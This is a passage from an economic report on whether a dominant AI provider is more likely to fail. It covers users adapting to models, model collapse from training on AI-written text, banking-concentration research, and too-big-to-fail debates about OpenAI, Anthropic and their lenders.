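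The provider could also foresee the problem. At a 50% share, each error is 0.625 times the size of the previous one, so k is 1.25 and trouble starts at an 80% share. Such estimates should be treated with caution, because there was little warning in the Millennium Bridge's movement until the crowd passed 156.

### People who adapt to the leading model

Foundation models are subject to the same feedback when people change their behaviour to suit them. Suppose employers use the leading model to sort job applications, and the model has learned that a certain phrase is a good sign. The phrase appears in 40% of strong applications and 10% of weak ones, so if the two groups are equally large, 80% of the applicants who use it are strong. Once applicants learn this, 60% of those who had left the phrase out add it. Now 76% of strong applicants and 64% of weak ones use it, so only 54% of the applicants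 who use it are strong, and the same model makes many more mistakes.

If a model read only one application in twenty, few applicants would bother to learn which phrases it favors. They have more reason to learn them when the model is dominant, and its error rate rises as they do. Ten equal providers would be safer only if their models favored different phrases, and the evidence on correlated errors suggests that many of the favored phrases would be the same.

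Fraudsters can adapt more precisely because anyone can rent the leading model and test messages on it. If a bank's filter uses that model and catches each scam message with an independent 90% probability, a criminal who tries ten drafts has a 65% chance of finding at least one that gets through. Fraudsters can do the same with a small provider's model, but a successful message would then get past the filters of fewer banks.

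With computer code, adaptation might make the model more reliable. If the leading model tends to suggest a certain free library, programmers who follow its suggestions will publish more code that uses that library, and the next model will have more correct examples to learn from. That model would then make fewer mistakes for most users but more for those who chose a neglected library.

People in financial markets have adapted to popular methods, as when traders sold ahead of the portfolio insurers. The claim that people will adapt to a foundation model enough to raise its failure rate is still only a prediction.

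### Models trained on earlier models' text

A model can also change its own future training data. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, which *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes as increasingly full of AI-written material that readers can't tell from the rest. Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known warning about this in Nature in 2024. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises that result and others from the same year as showing that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output can lose rare cases and variety. Researchers call this model collapse.

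Suppose one document in 1,000 describes a rare disease, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 documents. Like the lender with 1,000 records, the developer has a 37% chance of missing the rare case entirely. If the model writes the 1,000 training documents for its successor, choosing topics at the rates in its own training set, the disease may disappear in that round instead. If each new model does the same, the chance that the disease has disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten, and no later model can recover it once it has gone.

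This assumes that each model's text replaces all the earlier text. In reply, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that results can be very different when developers add AI text to the real text they already have. In the example, a disease that appeared in the original 1,000 documents would then never vanish. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* adds that even this approach avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, which Barzilai and Shamir set out in 2025.

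Experiments often lie between those extremes. In *SIGMA* (2026), each language model writes one continuation for every real passage, and the next model trains on a mixture of real and AI-written text. The mixture's total size stays fixed, so every AI-written passage replaces a real one. Such tests probably exaggerate the danger for a developer that can keep its old text and add to it.

Papers from 2026 still disagree about how much AI-generated data is safe to train on. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion can cause collapse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied models that generate images by removing noise, and found that they stayed stable when 90% of the data in each training round was fresh. According to *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier researchers had found AI data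 harmful in some settings, manageable in others, and sometimes helpful. A November paper, *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), cites new work on simple statistical models that argues collapse is avoidable even as real data vanish.

Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Some researchers use it for a model that gets worse with each round until it is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* uses it for any model that does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model could meet the second definition and still be better than its predecessor.

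Most of this research concerns how much AI text a model trains on, not which company's model wrote it. Dominance matters if a model's own text is worse for its successors than a rival's text. Suppose 40% of new training text is AI-written, and the leader's model wrote a share s of that. Each new model makes one unit of fresh error and also inherits its predecessor's errors in proportion to the predecessor's share of the training text, which is 0.4 × s. The total error then settles at:

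1 / (1 − 0.4 × s)

That is 1.25 units at a 50% share and 1.56 at 90%. Dominance makes the model worse, but the errors level off because at least 60% of the text still comes from people. If the models' own text made up all the training data, each round would add another unit of error without limit. The calculation also assumes that rivals' text contains different mistakes. If rivals make the same mistakes, perhaps because they trained on the leader's outputs, the leader's market share hardly matters.

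According to *SynthSentry* (2026), experiments have produced collapse in image generators, code models and language models. In language models, the text stays fluent but becomes less accurate, so customers might be slow to notice. These are laboratory results, though, and commercial models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the web. Any damage from that text has so far been smaller than the gains from better training.

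*SynthSentry* also points out that the earlier experiments give developers no way to decide whether an unlabelled collection of text contains too much AI writing. A dominant provider has an advantage here because it can keep a record of what its own model wrote, while a small rival has no such record of the leader's text. If the leader with a 90% share removed four-fifths of its own text before training, its error would settle at about 1.11 units instead of 1.56.

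## What banking shows about concentration and crises

Banking offers more evidence than any other industry on whether dominance makes failure more likely, and economists have argued for decades about whether a few big banks are safer than many small ones. AI providers have only a few years of outage notices, while banks publish balance sheets every year, regulators record which banks close, and some countries have data going back to the nineteenth century.

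In this section, failure means insolvency or forced closure. A systemic banking crisis is a joint failure, in which much of a country's banking system gets into trouble at once. A country whose large banks almost never close may still have crises as often as its neighbours.

### Profits worth protecting

One theory, which Michael Keeley set out in 1990, is that a bank's owners have more reason to be careful when it has few competitors. When a bank fails, its owners' direct losses are limited to what they invested, and depositors or a government insurer bear the rest. But the owners also lose the profits the bank would have earned in future, which economists call its franchise value. These profits are larger when the bank has few competitors.

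Suppose a bank earns $5 million a year from safe loans, and its owners value its future profits at ten times that. For one year they could make riskier loans, with a 90% chance of earning an extra $4 million and a 10% chance of ruining the bank. The extra earnings are worth $3.6 million on average. The owners would also have a 10% chance of losing $55 million (this year's profit and all the future ones), an average loss of $5.5 million, so they stay with safe loans. If competition cut the annual profit to $2 million, the average loss would fall to $2.2 million, and the owners would gain on average from making the riskier loans.

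The theory's supporters add that a large bank can spread its loans over more industries and regions, and that supervisors can watch three banks more easily than 300. Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale built models in which concentration makes banking more stable.

The early American evidence was mixed. *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2005) reports Keeley's finding that large banks took more risk after states increased competition in the 1980s by relaxing their limits on bank branches. Jayaratne and Strahan, however, found that deregulation in the same decade lowered banks' loan losses.

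### Higher loan rates and riskier borrowers

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) argued in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that the older theory leaves out borrowers. A bank with few competitors can charge more for its loans, and a borrower that owes more has a stronger reason to take risks.

Suppose a firm borrows $100 from a bank and can choose between two projects. One always pays $130. The other pays $135 four times in five and otherwise pays $70, all of which goes to the bank. If the firm owes the bank $105, it makes $25 from the safe project and an average of $24 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one. If it owes $115, it makes $15 from the safe project and an average of $16 from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one.

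The bank still gains from the higher rate, because it gets back $106 on average instead of $105. But a fifth of its borrowers now default, and in a recession many more might default together. In this example, the bank's market power makes it more likely to fail, even though its managers take no gamble themselves.

The two theories suggest opposite policies. De Nicolo and Boyd (2003), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, complained that the older theory had led regulators to encourage mergers when banks were unstable.

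*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010), by David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo, combines two effects of competition among banks. Competition lowers loan rates, which makes borrowers safer but also reduces the interest from good loans that banks use to cover losses on bad ones. In the model, the risk of bank failure follows a U-shaped curve, first falling and then rising as more banks enter a market.

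The table illustrates the idea with made-up default rates. The bank loses $50 on each $100 loan that defaults and earns a margin of m dollars on each loan that is repaid. If it has nothing else to absorb losses, it fails when the share of loans that default exceeds m/(m + 50).

| Margin on a good $100 loan | Defaults that would sink the bank | Usual default rate | Room for a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
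| $15 (one bank) | 23% | 18% | 5 points |
| $10 (a few banks) | 17% | 6% | 11 points |
| $5 (many banks) | 9% | 4% | 5 points |
| $2 (very many banks) | 4% | 3% | 1 point |

If the curve has this shape, a merger could make banks safer in a country with hundreds of them and riskier in a country with two. Calice (2025) similarly argues in *Navigating the Competition-Stability Nexus in Financial Services* that regulators should adjust their rules to a financial system's position on the curve relating competition to stability.

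### Why concentration and competition are different measures

Concentration is the share of a market that the largest firms hold, and competition is how hard firms must work to keep their customers. Higher concentration often comes with less competition, but not always. A country could have 300 equal banks, each the only one in its town. The three largest would hold only 1% of the market, yet every bank would be a local monopoly. Customers would be much better protected in a country with only three banks if all three operated in every town and a foreign bank could enter within a month.

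Researchers often measure competition directly with the H-statistic, which John Panzar and James Rosse devised. It estimates how much a bank's revenue changes when its costs rise. If all costs rise by 10%, banks in a perfectly competitive market have to pass on the full increase, so their revenue rises by 10% and H is 1. A monopolist that raises its price in response loses so much business that its revenue falls, which makes H negative.

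AI has a similar gap between the two measures. Three companies hold most of the business market for foundation models. But the share of firms using Claude more than doubled in the year to March 2026, which would be very unlikely if customers were stuck with their existing providers.

### Comparing countries

The best-known cross-country test is by Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine, who published it as *Bank concentration, competition, and crises* (2006). Their 2005 companion paper gives the method in detail. They studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997, which had 47 systemic crises between them. They counted a crisis if any of four things happened:

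- The government took emergency measures, such as freezing deposits.
- It nationalised banks on a large scale.
- Bad loans reached 10% of the banking system's assets.
- The rescue cost at least 2% of national income.

The study measured concentration as the share of a country's banking assets held by its three largest banks, which averaged 72% and ranged from under 20% in the United States to 100% in many African countries. It estimated each country's chance of a crisis in a given year, allowing for growth, inflation, interest rates and other conditions.

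More concentrated banking systems had fewer crises. An increase of one standard deviation in concentration lowered the annual chance of a crisis by about one percentage point, from an average of four percent. The result held when Beck and colleagues dropped small countries, African countries or the richest countries from the sample. They also checked whether concentrated systems had rarer but more expensive crises, and found no reliable link between concentration and cost.

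A lack of competition does not seem to explain the result. Countries that turned away more applicants for banking licences had more crises, as did those that restricted what banks could do. Both rules should protect existing banks' profits, so Keeley's theory predicts the opposite. (These data are weak, because the surveys of banking rules date from 1999, after the crises.)

Beck and colleagues think diversification is a more likely explanation. When they controlled for the size of each country's economy, the link between concentration and crises disappeared. A big economy gives banks more kinds of borrower, though its size is only a very rough measure of how well its banks spread their loans.

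Schaeck, Cihak and Wolfe (2009), in *Are Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?*, reached a different conclusion about concentration. They measured competition in 45 countries with the H-statistic and found that more competitive systems had fewer crises and went longer before having one. When they added concentration to the analysis, more concentrated systems had more crises and had them sooner. Both teams did find that competition, or the rules that permit it, was associated with stability.

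Even the finding on competition is fragile. Other researchers reproduced Schaeck and colleagues' results with the original data, but when they used updated versions of the same data, the link between competition and stability was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Other studies measure the risk of individual banks instead of counting crises. *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) covered about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 in 134 non-industrialised countries, and found in both groups that banks in less competitive markets had a higher estimated risk of failure. Beck and colleagues also cite work from 2003 in which the five largest banks were more fragile in countries with more concentrated systems. These findings are compatible with a lower rate of systemic crises, since individual banks may be more likely to fail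 while a systemic crisis becomes less likely.

Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, pooled 598 estimates from 31 studies. On average, the estimates suggested little connection between competition and stability, but results varied systematically with how researchers defined the two. A single study that finds a strong effect in either direction is therefore weak evidence.

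### The largest banks since 1870

*Survival of the Biggest* (Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann, 2023) uses the balance sheets of more than 11,000 commercial banks in 17 rich countries since 1870. It defines large banks as the five biggest in each country, and a crisis as an unusually sharp fall in bank lending relative to the size of the economy.

Research on banking crises found no difference in how often they struck countries with more and less dominant large banks, under either of two definitions of a crisis. But when a crisis occurred, the wider economy suffered more where a few banks dominated. In this report's terms, dominance raised the severity of joint failure but not its probability.

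Individual large banks were less careful than their size might suggest. The comparison below, which Baron and colleagues presented in March 2026, shows how a country's five largest banks differed from its other banks around the same crisis.

| The five largest banks, compared with others | Where they held at least half of bank assets | Where they held less than half |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in lending before the crisis | 4.6 points higher | 3.7 points lower |
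| Owners' equity, as a share of assets | 3.7 points lower | 0.8 points lower |
| Return on shares during the crisis | 7.7 points worse | 0.1 points better |

Equity is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else's. The largest banks in concentrated systems had equity of about 5.5% of their assets, compared with about 9.2% at other banks. A fall of about 5.5% in the value of those large banks' assets would have wiped out their equity.

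This is the closest banking comes to showing that dominance makes a firm riskier, but there are two problems. About 3.2 points of the 4.6-point difference in lending came from buying other banks, which moves existing loans from one bank to another. And all 17 countries moved towards systems dominated by large banks, so the crises in the left-hand column are probably more recent, and changes in regulation or in banking itself could account for some of the difference.

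The largest banks took more risk but seldom closed. During crises and the three years after them, about 1.4% of top-five banks failed, compared with about 3.4% of other banks. Baron and colleagues found only four outright failures of a top-five bank in the whole period they studied.

Canada's history shows how misleading a count of bank failures can be. Historians have often contrasted its few large, stable banks with the fragmented and panic-prone American system. Baron and colleagues point out that in the Great Depression, Canada ranked nearly worst of 17 countries for falls in lending and losses to bank shareholders. Yet few Canadian banks closed, which other historians attribute to implicit government guarantees and lenient regulators.

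### Rescue, and the expectation of it

To explain why big banks survive, Baron and colleagues examined the 20 largest banks in each crisis and identified those on the verge of failure. They counted a bank if it failed, sold itself in distress or lost more than 90% of its share value. They then used historical records to find out what happened to each.

| Banks on the verge of failure | Five largest (88 banks) | Sixth to twentieth (174 banks) |
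|---|---|---|
| Government rescued the bank | 64% | 13% |
| Bank survived | 78% | 26% |
| All creditors avoided losses | 90% | 59% |

In September 2008 the US government seized Washington Mutual, the country's sixth-largest bank, and sold it to JPMorgan Chase. Some of Washington Mutual's lenders lost their money. Two months later the government guaranteed $300 billion of troubled assets at Citigroup, then the largest bank, and put in $20 billion of new money. Similarly, in 1921 the Dutch authorities saved their second-largest bank and let the ninth-largest wind itself down.

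Baron and colleagues calculate that without rescues the survival rates would have been almost equal, at 14% (78 minus 64) for the top five banks and 13% (26 minus 13) for the others. This assumes that every rescued bank would otherwise have closed. Among the banks that governments did not rescue, 39% of the large ones survived (14 of every 36), compared with 15% of the smaller ones (13 of every 87). Large banks may therefore have some advantage apart from rescues, though governments probably chose not to rescue the ones that looked strong enough to recover.

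An unexpected rescue would not change how a bank behaved beforehand, so to show moral hazard, researchers have to compare banks that expected help with similar banks that did not. *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) does this with German banks from 1995 to 2006. Regional politics affected whether a troubled bank got help but had no direct effect on how risky it was, so the paper uses political differences to separate the expectation of rescue from the bank's condition. An increase of two standard deviations in that expectation raised the probability that a bank got into serious trouble from 6.6% to 9.4%.

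In *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* (2011), Reint Gropp, Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel used credit ratings to estimate which banks in rich countries investors expected governments to save. They found that these protected banks did not take more risk unless the state owned them, but that unprotected banks took more risk the more of the market their protected competitors held.

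Keeley's theory explains why. Lenders charge a protected bank less because they expect the government to repay them if it fails, so the bank can offer customers better rates. Its rivals have to match those rates, which cuts their profits. A rival whose annual profit falls from $5 million to $2 million now gains from the gamble it would have refused before. If governments protect the leading AI provider, its dominance may raise its rivals' failure rates more than its own.

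After the 2008 financial crisis, governments tried to make bank rescues less likely. They required the largest banks to hold more capital, supervised them more closely and drew up ways to close them without public money. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, concluded in a 2021 evaluation that the banks had become more resilient and that signs of moral hazard had weakened. It also found that obstacles to closing a very large bank remained. Because governments introduced the reforms together, it is hard to tell from the evaluation how much of the improvement came from lower expectations of rescue and how much from extra capital.

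### Runs and contagion

A bank can fail without making bad loans, because it takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money for years. Suppose a bank has $100 million of deposits, $20 million in cash, and loans worth $90 million if it waits for borrowers to repay, but only half that if it sells them today. Depositors who believe the others will stay can safely stay too, since the bank has $110 million in assets. But the bank can raise only $65 million today, so depositors who believe everyone else will withdraw have reason to withdraw before the money runs out, and that belief alone can make the bank fail.

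Deposit insurance prevents most runs because insured customers get their money back even if their bank fails. But it also removes their reason to care how much risk the bank takes.

Size helps a bank in a run. When a bank's shares lost at least 90% of their value, deposits fell by about 13% at a top-five bank and by about 24% at a smaller one, according to Baron and colleagues. Depositors may expect the government to save a large bank, or may move their money wherever they think others will move theirs. In the second case, each depositor who moves weakens the small banks and strengthens the large ones, so dominance makes the leader less likely to fail.

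Trouble also spreads through loans between banks. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that close links between banks contain small losses but spread large ones.

In a simple example, five banks each owe the other banks $100 million in total and are owed the same amount. Each has $10 million to spare after paying its depositors, who are paid before other banks. Bank A then loses $45 million on its own investments. Its spare cash covers $10 million of the loss, so it pays the other banks $35 million less than it owes.

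If A owes money only to B, B owes only to C, and so on in a ring, B loses the whole $35 million. B covers $10 million and pays C $25 million too little, C pays D $15 million too little, and D pays E $5 million too little. E can cover that loss, but the other four banks fail. If every bank instead owes equal amounts to all the others, the four banks other than A lose $8.75 million each, which they can cover, so only A fails.

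If A loses $80 million in the fully linked system, the other four lose $17.5 million each, and all of them fail. If A and B had dealt only with each other, and C, D and E only among themselves, A and B would fail and the other three would lose nothing.

| How the banks are linked | Failures if A loses $45 million | Failures if A loses $80 million |
|---|---|---|
| In a ring | 4 | 5 |
| All to all, equally | 1 | 5 |
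| Two separate groups | 2 | 2 |

In the fully linked system, links let the banks share A's loss until it passes $50 million, the five banks' combined spare cash. Beyond that, links only spread the loss to more banks, whereas in separate groups A's own depositors bear more of it. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey, describes a similar trade-off, in which full links are safest when shocks are mostly small and no links are safest when large ones are likely.

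In the main results of Acemoglu and colleagues, all banks are the same size, so the theory is about links between banks, not dominance. They do conclude that when shocks are large, the bank that matters most is the one with the closest financial ties to all the others, which need not be the biggest. They also cite simulations by Gai, Haldane and Kapadia in which greater concentration made a network of banks more fragile.

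### The European report on AI and systemic risk

In December 2025 the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board applied ideas from banking to AI. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, list five sources of risk to the financial system:

- **Liquidity mismatch:** institutions owe money that people can withdraw at once but own assets that take time to sell.
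- **Common exposure:** many institutions face the same danger, such as a wave of mortgage defaults.
- **Interconnectedness:** one institution's losses reach others through contracts and loans.
- **Lack of substitutes:** few suppliers can provide an essential service.
- **Leverage:** institutions fund themselves mostly with debt, so small losses force them to sell.

Cecchetti and colleagues then match these five sources with 11 existing features of AI and two possible future ones, including loss of human control. The difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five. The concentration of providers and the use of similar models by many firms each contribute to four. The matching shows only whether they see a connection, not how strong it is, and they warn that a feature with two connections could be more dangerous than one with four.

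Most of what they write about concentration is about how severe failures would be and whether they would happen together, including the cost of replacing a provider that gets into trouble. They address how likely trouble is only when they remark that providers may care less about financial stability than banks' supervisors do, and may build products that reflect those priorities. But that could be equally true of a small software company.

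Several of their other claims are about how likely a crisis is. When AI gives good advice in calm markets, people may trust it more and take bigger risks. A model trained on few extreme events may underestimate the chance of another, which also encourages risk-taking. People tend to abandon an algorithm quickly after seeing it make a mistake, so discovering a flaw might make investors rush to undo every decision based on it.

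Only the sudden loss of trust depends much on market share, because a flaw in a dominant model could make most investors sell at once, much as the portfolio insurers did in 1987. Excessive trust is a concern with any AI that performs well, whoever sells it. The committee argues its case without data on how often AI has caused such problems.

Cecchetti and colleagues think the danger comes from how people choose to use AI, and add that AI could help banks spot risks sooner. They propose, among other things, that AI providers have "skin in the game", meaning that they bear some of the losses their products cause. In Keeley's terms, this would give a provider something to lose even if its customers stayed.

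### What carries over to AI providers

The theory of franchise value applies fairly well to AI providers, since one that expects years of profit has more to lose from a disaster than a struggling one does. But most AI failures are too small to end a company. The careful bank in the first example was protecting $55 million, whereas a provider that has an outage risks only the business of customers who would leave over it. The theory therefore fits catastrophic faults and breaches better than ordinary outages.

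Boyd and de Nicoló's argument has no obvious counterpart for AI providers. A bank's survival depends on its borrowers repaying, so it suffers when high interest rates lead them to take bigger risks. An AI provider that raises its prices may lose customers, but the remaining ones pay for what they use, and their bad decisions seldom threaten the provider.

Banks also differ from AI companies in their leverage. A bank with equity of 5.5% can fail because of a modest fall in the value of its loans. AI companies can run out of money too, as the next section discusses, but outages, breaches and harmful answers have nothing to do with how much a company has borrowed. The evidence from banking therefore bears mainly on insolvency, only one of the five kinds of failure.

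Depositors who rush to withdraw their money can endanger a bank, but an AI provider doesn't face this kind of run because its customers have little money deposited there. Customers who leave a struggling provider reduce the load on its computers, which makes an outage there less likely. They increase the load on the provider they move to and make an outage more likely there, as may have happened when users rushed to Claude in March 2026.

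AI customers have no equivalent of deposit insurance, so they still have a reason to care about a provider's quality, even if many of them check it very little.

Contagion is the banking theory that carries over best to AI providers, with failover in place of loans. In the earlier example, eight equal providers have ten users each and room for 15. If two fail, their 20 users fit into the 30 spare places at the other six. If three fail at once, there are only 25 spare places for their 30 users, and all eight providers may go down. As with the five banks, the links protect everyone until the shock exceeds the spare capacity of the whole system, and then they spread it. But a provider can turn newcomers away, whereas a bank can't refuse a loss on money it has already lent.

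## Rescue expectations and official oversight of the largest AI companies

Lenders charge a large bank less if they expect a government to rescue it, and the German evidence suggests that such a bank then takes more risk. Investors might come to treat a dominant AI provider the same way. In this section, failure means either insolvency or a loss of access that a government causes while the provider is healthy.

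The argument that dominance makes insolvency more likely has five steps:

1. Customers, suppliers and lenders come to depend on one company.
2. Investors conclude that the government would rescue it.
3. They charge it less for money, because they expect to be repaid either way.
4. The company uses the cheaper money to commit itself to more spending.
5. Its commitments outgrow its income, so it is more likely to run out of money.

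People call a company too big to fail when its collapse would do so much harm that they expect a rescue. Moral hazard is the extra risk a company takes because others will bear part of the loss. Dominance raises the failure rate through moral hazard only if all five steps hold.

### Who would lose money if OpenAI failed

The companies that build data centres for OpenAI depend on it most. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. According to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle's AI deals bring revenue potential but raise credit concerns* (2025), the rating agency Moody's had warned in July about Oracle's reliance on large commitments from a few customers.

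A second agency, S&P, lowered Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB- on 9 July 2026, as PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* reports. BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating. Many pension funds and insurers may hold only limited amounts of debt rated below it, which is called speculative grade, or junk.

The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* reports that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracts, and that Oracle could not fill its data centres if OpenAI collapsed. According to an analysis on Euronext, Oracle has $129.5 billion of debt and has signed roughly $260 billion of data-centre leases, which it must pay even if OpenAI does not pay Oracle.

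The economist Gary Smith, quoted in Mind Matters, argued in November 2025 that OpenAI's failure would not set off a crisis like that of 2008. Investment banks then had assets worth 30 to 40 times their owners' equity, so a 2.5% fall in asset values could bankrupt a bank at the top of that range. Smith reasoned that most large technology companies have little or no such leverage, so OpenAI's failure would not bankrupt the ones it owed money to.

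Smith's argument is convincing for Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which have plenty of work of their own for spare data centres. 董 reports in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”* that S&P still expects a collapse of OpenAI to seriously damage their balance sheets. That damage would still be far from bankruptcy. Oracle is the hardest case for Smith's argument, because most of its leases and much of its borrowing became public after he wrote. Even so, S&P gave Oracle's new rating a stable outlook, meaning it did not expect to lower the rating again soon.

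In Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser, describes how the damage could also spread without bankrupting any creditor. If OpenAI stumbled, other companies would feel less pressure to buy chips, and perhaps half of the AI investment then lifting US growth would stop. Chips are also collateral for billions of dollars of loans, so a fall in their price would leave lenders with less to seize if borrowers defaulted.

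Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked in August 2026 whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail. *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the big technology companies' AI spending commitments at nearly $2.4 trillion. It also reports a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 financial crisis did.

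Schmid asked about an industry, and an industry can be too big to fail without a dominant company. If ten equal developers had together made the same commitments with the same borrowed money, lenders would have as much at stake. A government that feared for the whole economy might rescue several of them at once. A developer's dominance matters more for a supplier like Oracle, which has tied about half of its contracts to one customer.

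### The "backstop" remark and the promises not to rescue

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that the company hoped banks, private equity and perhaps governments would help finance its chips. According to TheBlaze, she said a guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing" and increase the amount lenders would advance. These two effects are the third and fourth steps of the argument. At the time, OpenAI had about $1.4 trillion of commitments and annual revenue of around $20 billion, according to Storyboard18.

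Friar withdrew the remark that night, saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking one (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* quotes both Altman and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, who had promised "no federal bailout for AI". Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that officials said the idea was not being considered.

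Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, was still worried that OpenAI was laying the groundwork for government guarantees. In her November 2025 *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren*, published on the Senate Banking Committee's website, she raised the possibility that the company was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the government would have no choice but to rescue it. OpenAI's contracts don't establish that motive, because it would have signed much the same ones if it had only wanted chips.

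On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, called on Congress to make clear that no AI company was too big to fail and that taxpayers would not fund a bailout.

Such promises are hard to believe because a government makes the real decision when a company is already collapsing. If a rescue would cost $50 billion and a collapse would cost the economy $300 billion, breaking a promise never to intervene would save a net $250 billion. In September 2008 the US authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and a day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG.

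A government's promise not to rescue an AI company is more believable if the company's collapse would do little harm. Bankruptcy does less damage to a technology company than to a bank. A US company can keep operating under court protection while it renegotiates its debts, as several large airlines have done, whereas a bank's depositors would rush to withdraw their money. An insolvent AI provider would still have its models, and a buyer could keep them running. But the provider would need cash for electricity and staff in the meantime, and customers might leave. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that there is no parallel with the banks, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley.

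A government might also save an AI company that it saw as essential to its rivalry with another country, even if no creditor was in danger. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* compares OpenAI with the East India Company, which Britain supported with subsidies and protective laws in the 1770s because its collapse would have weakened the empire. That help came with conditions, including closer state control under the Regulating Act of 1773.

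### What borrowing costs show

If lenders expected a rescue, a dominant AI company could borrow cheaply without a formal guarantee. Anthropic's chip financing allows a rough test, because only part of the debt has a guarantor. The lenders pay for chips that Anthropic leases, and its lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, has agreed to cover interest payments on that part of the debt if Anthropic falls short.

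The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* gives the interest rates for the deal in June 2026. 中财网's *黑石：Anthropic在IPO后或只能获得“垃圾”评级* (2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting, gives the October figure.

| Debt | Amount | Broadcom's support | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, senior | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| June, junior | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |
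| October, junior (the part that Blackstone's funds bought) | $9 billion | No | Over 10% |

In June lenders wanted 2.75 percentage points more when they had to rely on Anthropic alone than when Broadcom also backed the debt. Junior lenders are repaid only after senior ones, which explains part of the gap. But if everyone had expected the US government to repay Anthropic's lenders, Broadcom's backing would have been worth little and the two rates would have been close.

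The gap does not rule out a partial expectation of rescue. As a rough rule:

extra interest ≈ chance of default × chance of no rescue × share of the loan lost

If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default and expect no rescue, a premium of 2.75 points implies a default risk of about 4.6% a year. If they expect a 50% chance of a rescue, the same premium implies a default risk of about 9.2%. The premium alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a fairly safe company from a riskier one that might be rescued.

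The change over time is more informative. Anthropic became more important between June and October, yet its unsupported debt became more expensive. The increase doesn't prove that investors had lost faith in Anthropic, because the company was also seeking four times as much junior debt and investors had grown nervous about AI in general. But a growing belief in a rescue would have pushed the cost down.

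The US government depends on SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, to launch military satellites. If investors expected Washington to save any company in the industry, it would probably be this one. The most expensive part of SpaceX's first corporate bonds paid 6.65%, but *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that the most expensive part of its $40 billion of private loans in October would cost up to 8.75%. Private loans usually cost more than bonds, which explains some of the difference.

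Credit ratings also give little sign of an expected rescue. KBRA, a smaller rating agency, graded Anthropic BB+, the highest junk rating. KBRA had limited financial information and used a risk score in place of a full financial model, according to 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光*. Blackstone had told investors to expect an investment-grade rating by the end of 2026 but changed its forecast after guidance from the main agencies, according to 中财网. In September, Rao reported that bankers for OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing for investment grade (*OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, 2026). By late November, bond investors still expected Anthropic's debt to be junk, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026).

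Lenders have become more cautious about OpenAI too. According to 董, they cut a loan to the Japanese investor SoftBank from $10 billion to $6 billion because they found it hard to value the OpenAI shares that secured it. This is weaker evidence about expectations of a rescue, because shareholders often lose most of their money even when a government saves a company.

So the third step of the argument, that companies can raise money more cheaply because lenders expect a rescue, has little support at present. That could change quickly if a government did rescue an AI company, because lenders would then expect more rescues.

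### Cheaper money from suppliers

Anthropic borrows more cheaply because of a guarantee, but the guarantor is a supplier. On $24 billion of debt, paying 5.75% instead of 8.5% saves $660 million a year. In October, banks and Blackstone arranged another $63 billion for Anthropic's chips, and Broadcom supported the senior lenders, who provided about $43.5 billion, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Moody's warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short time.

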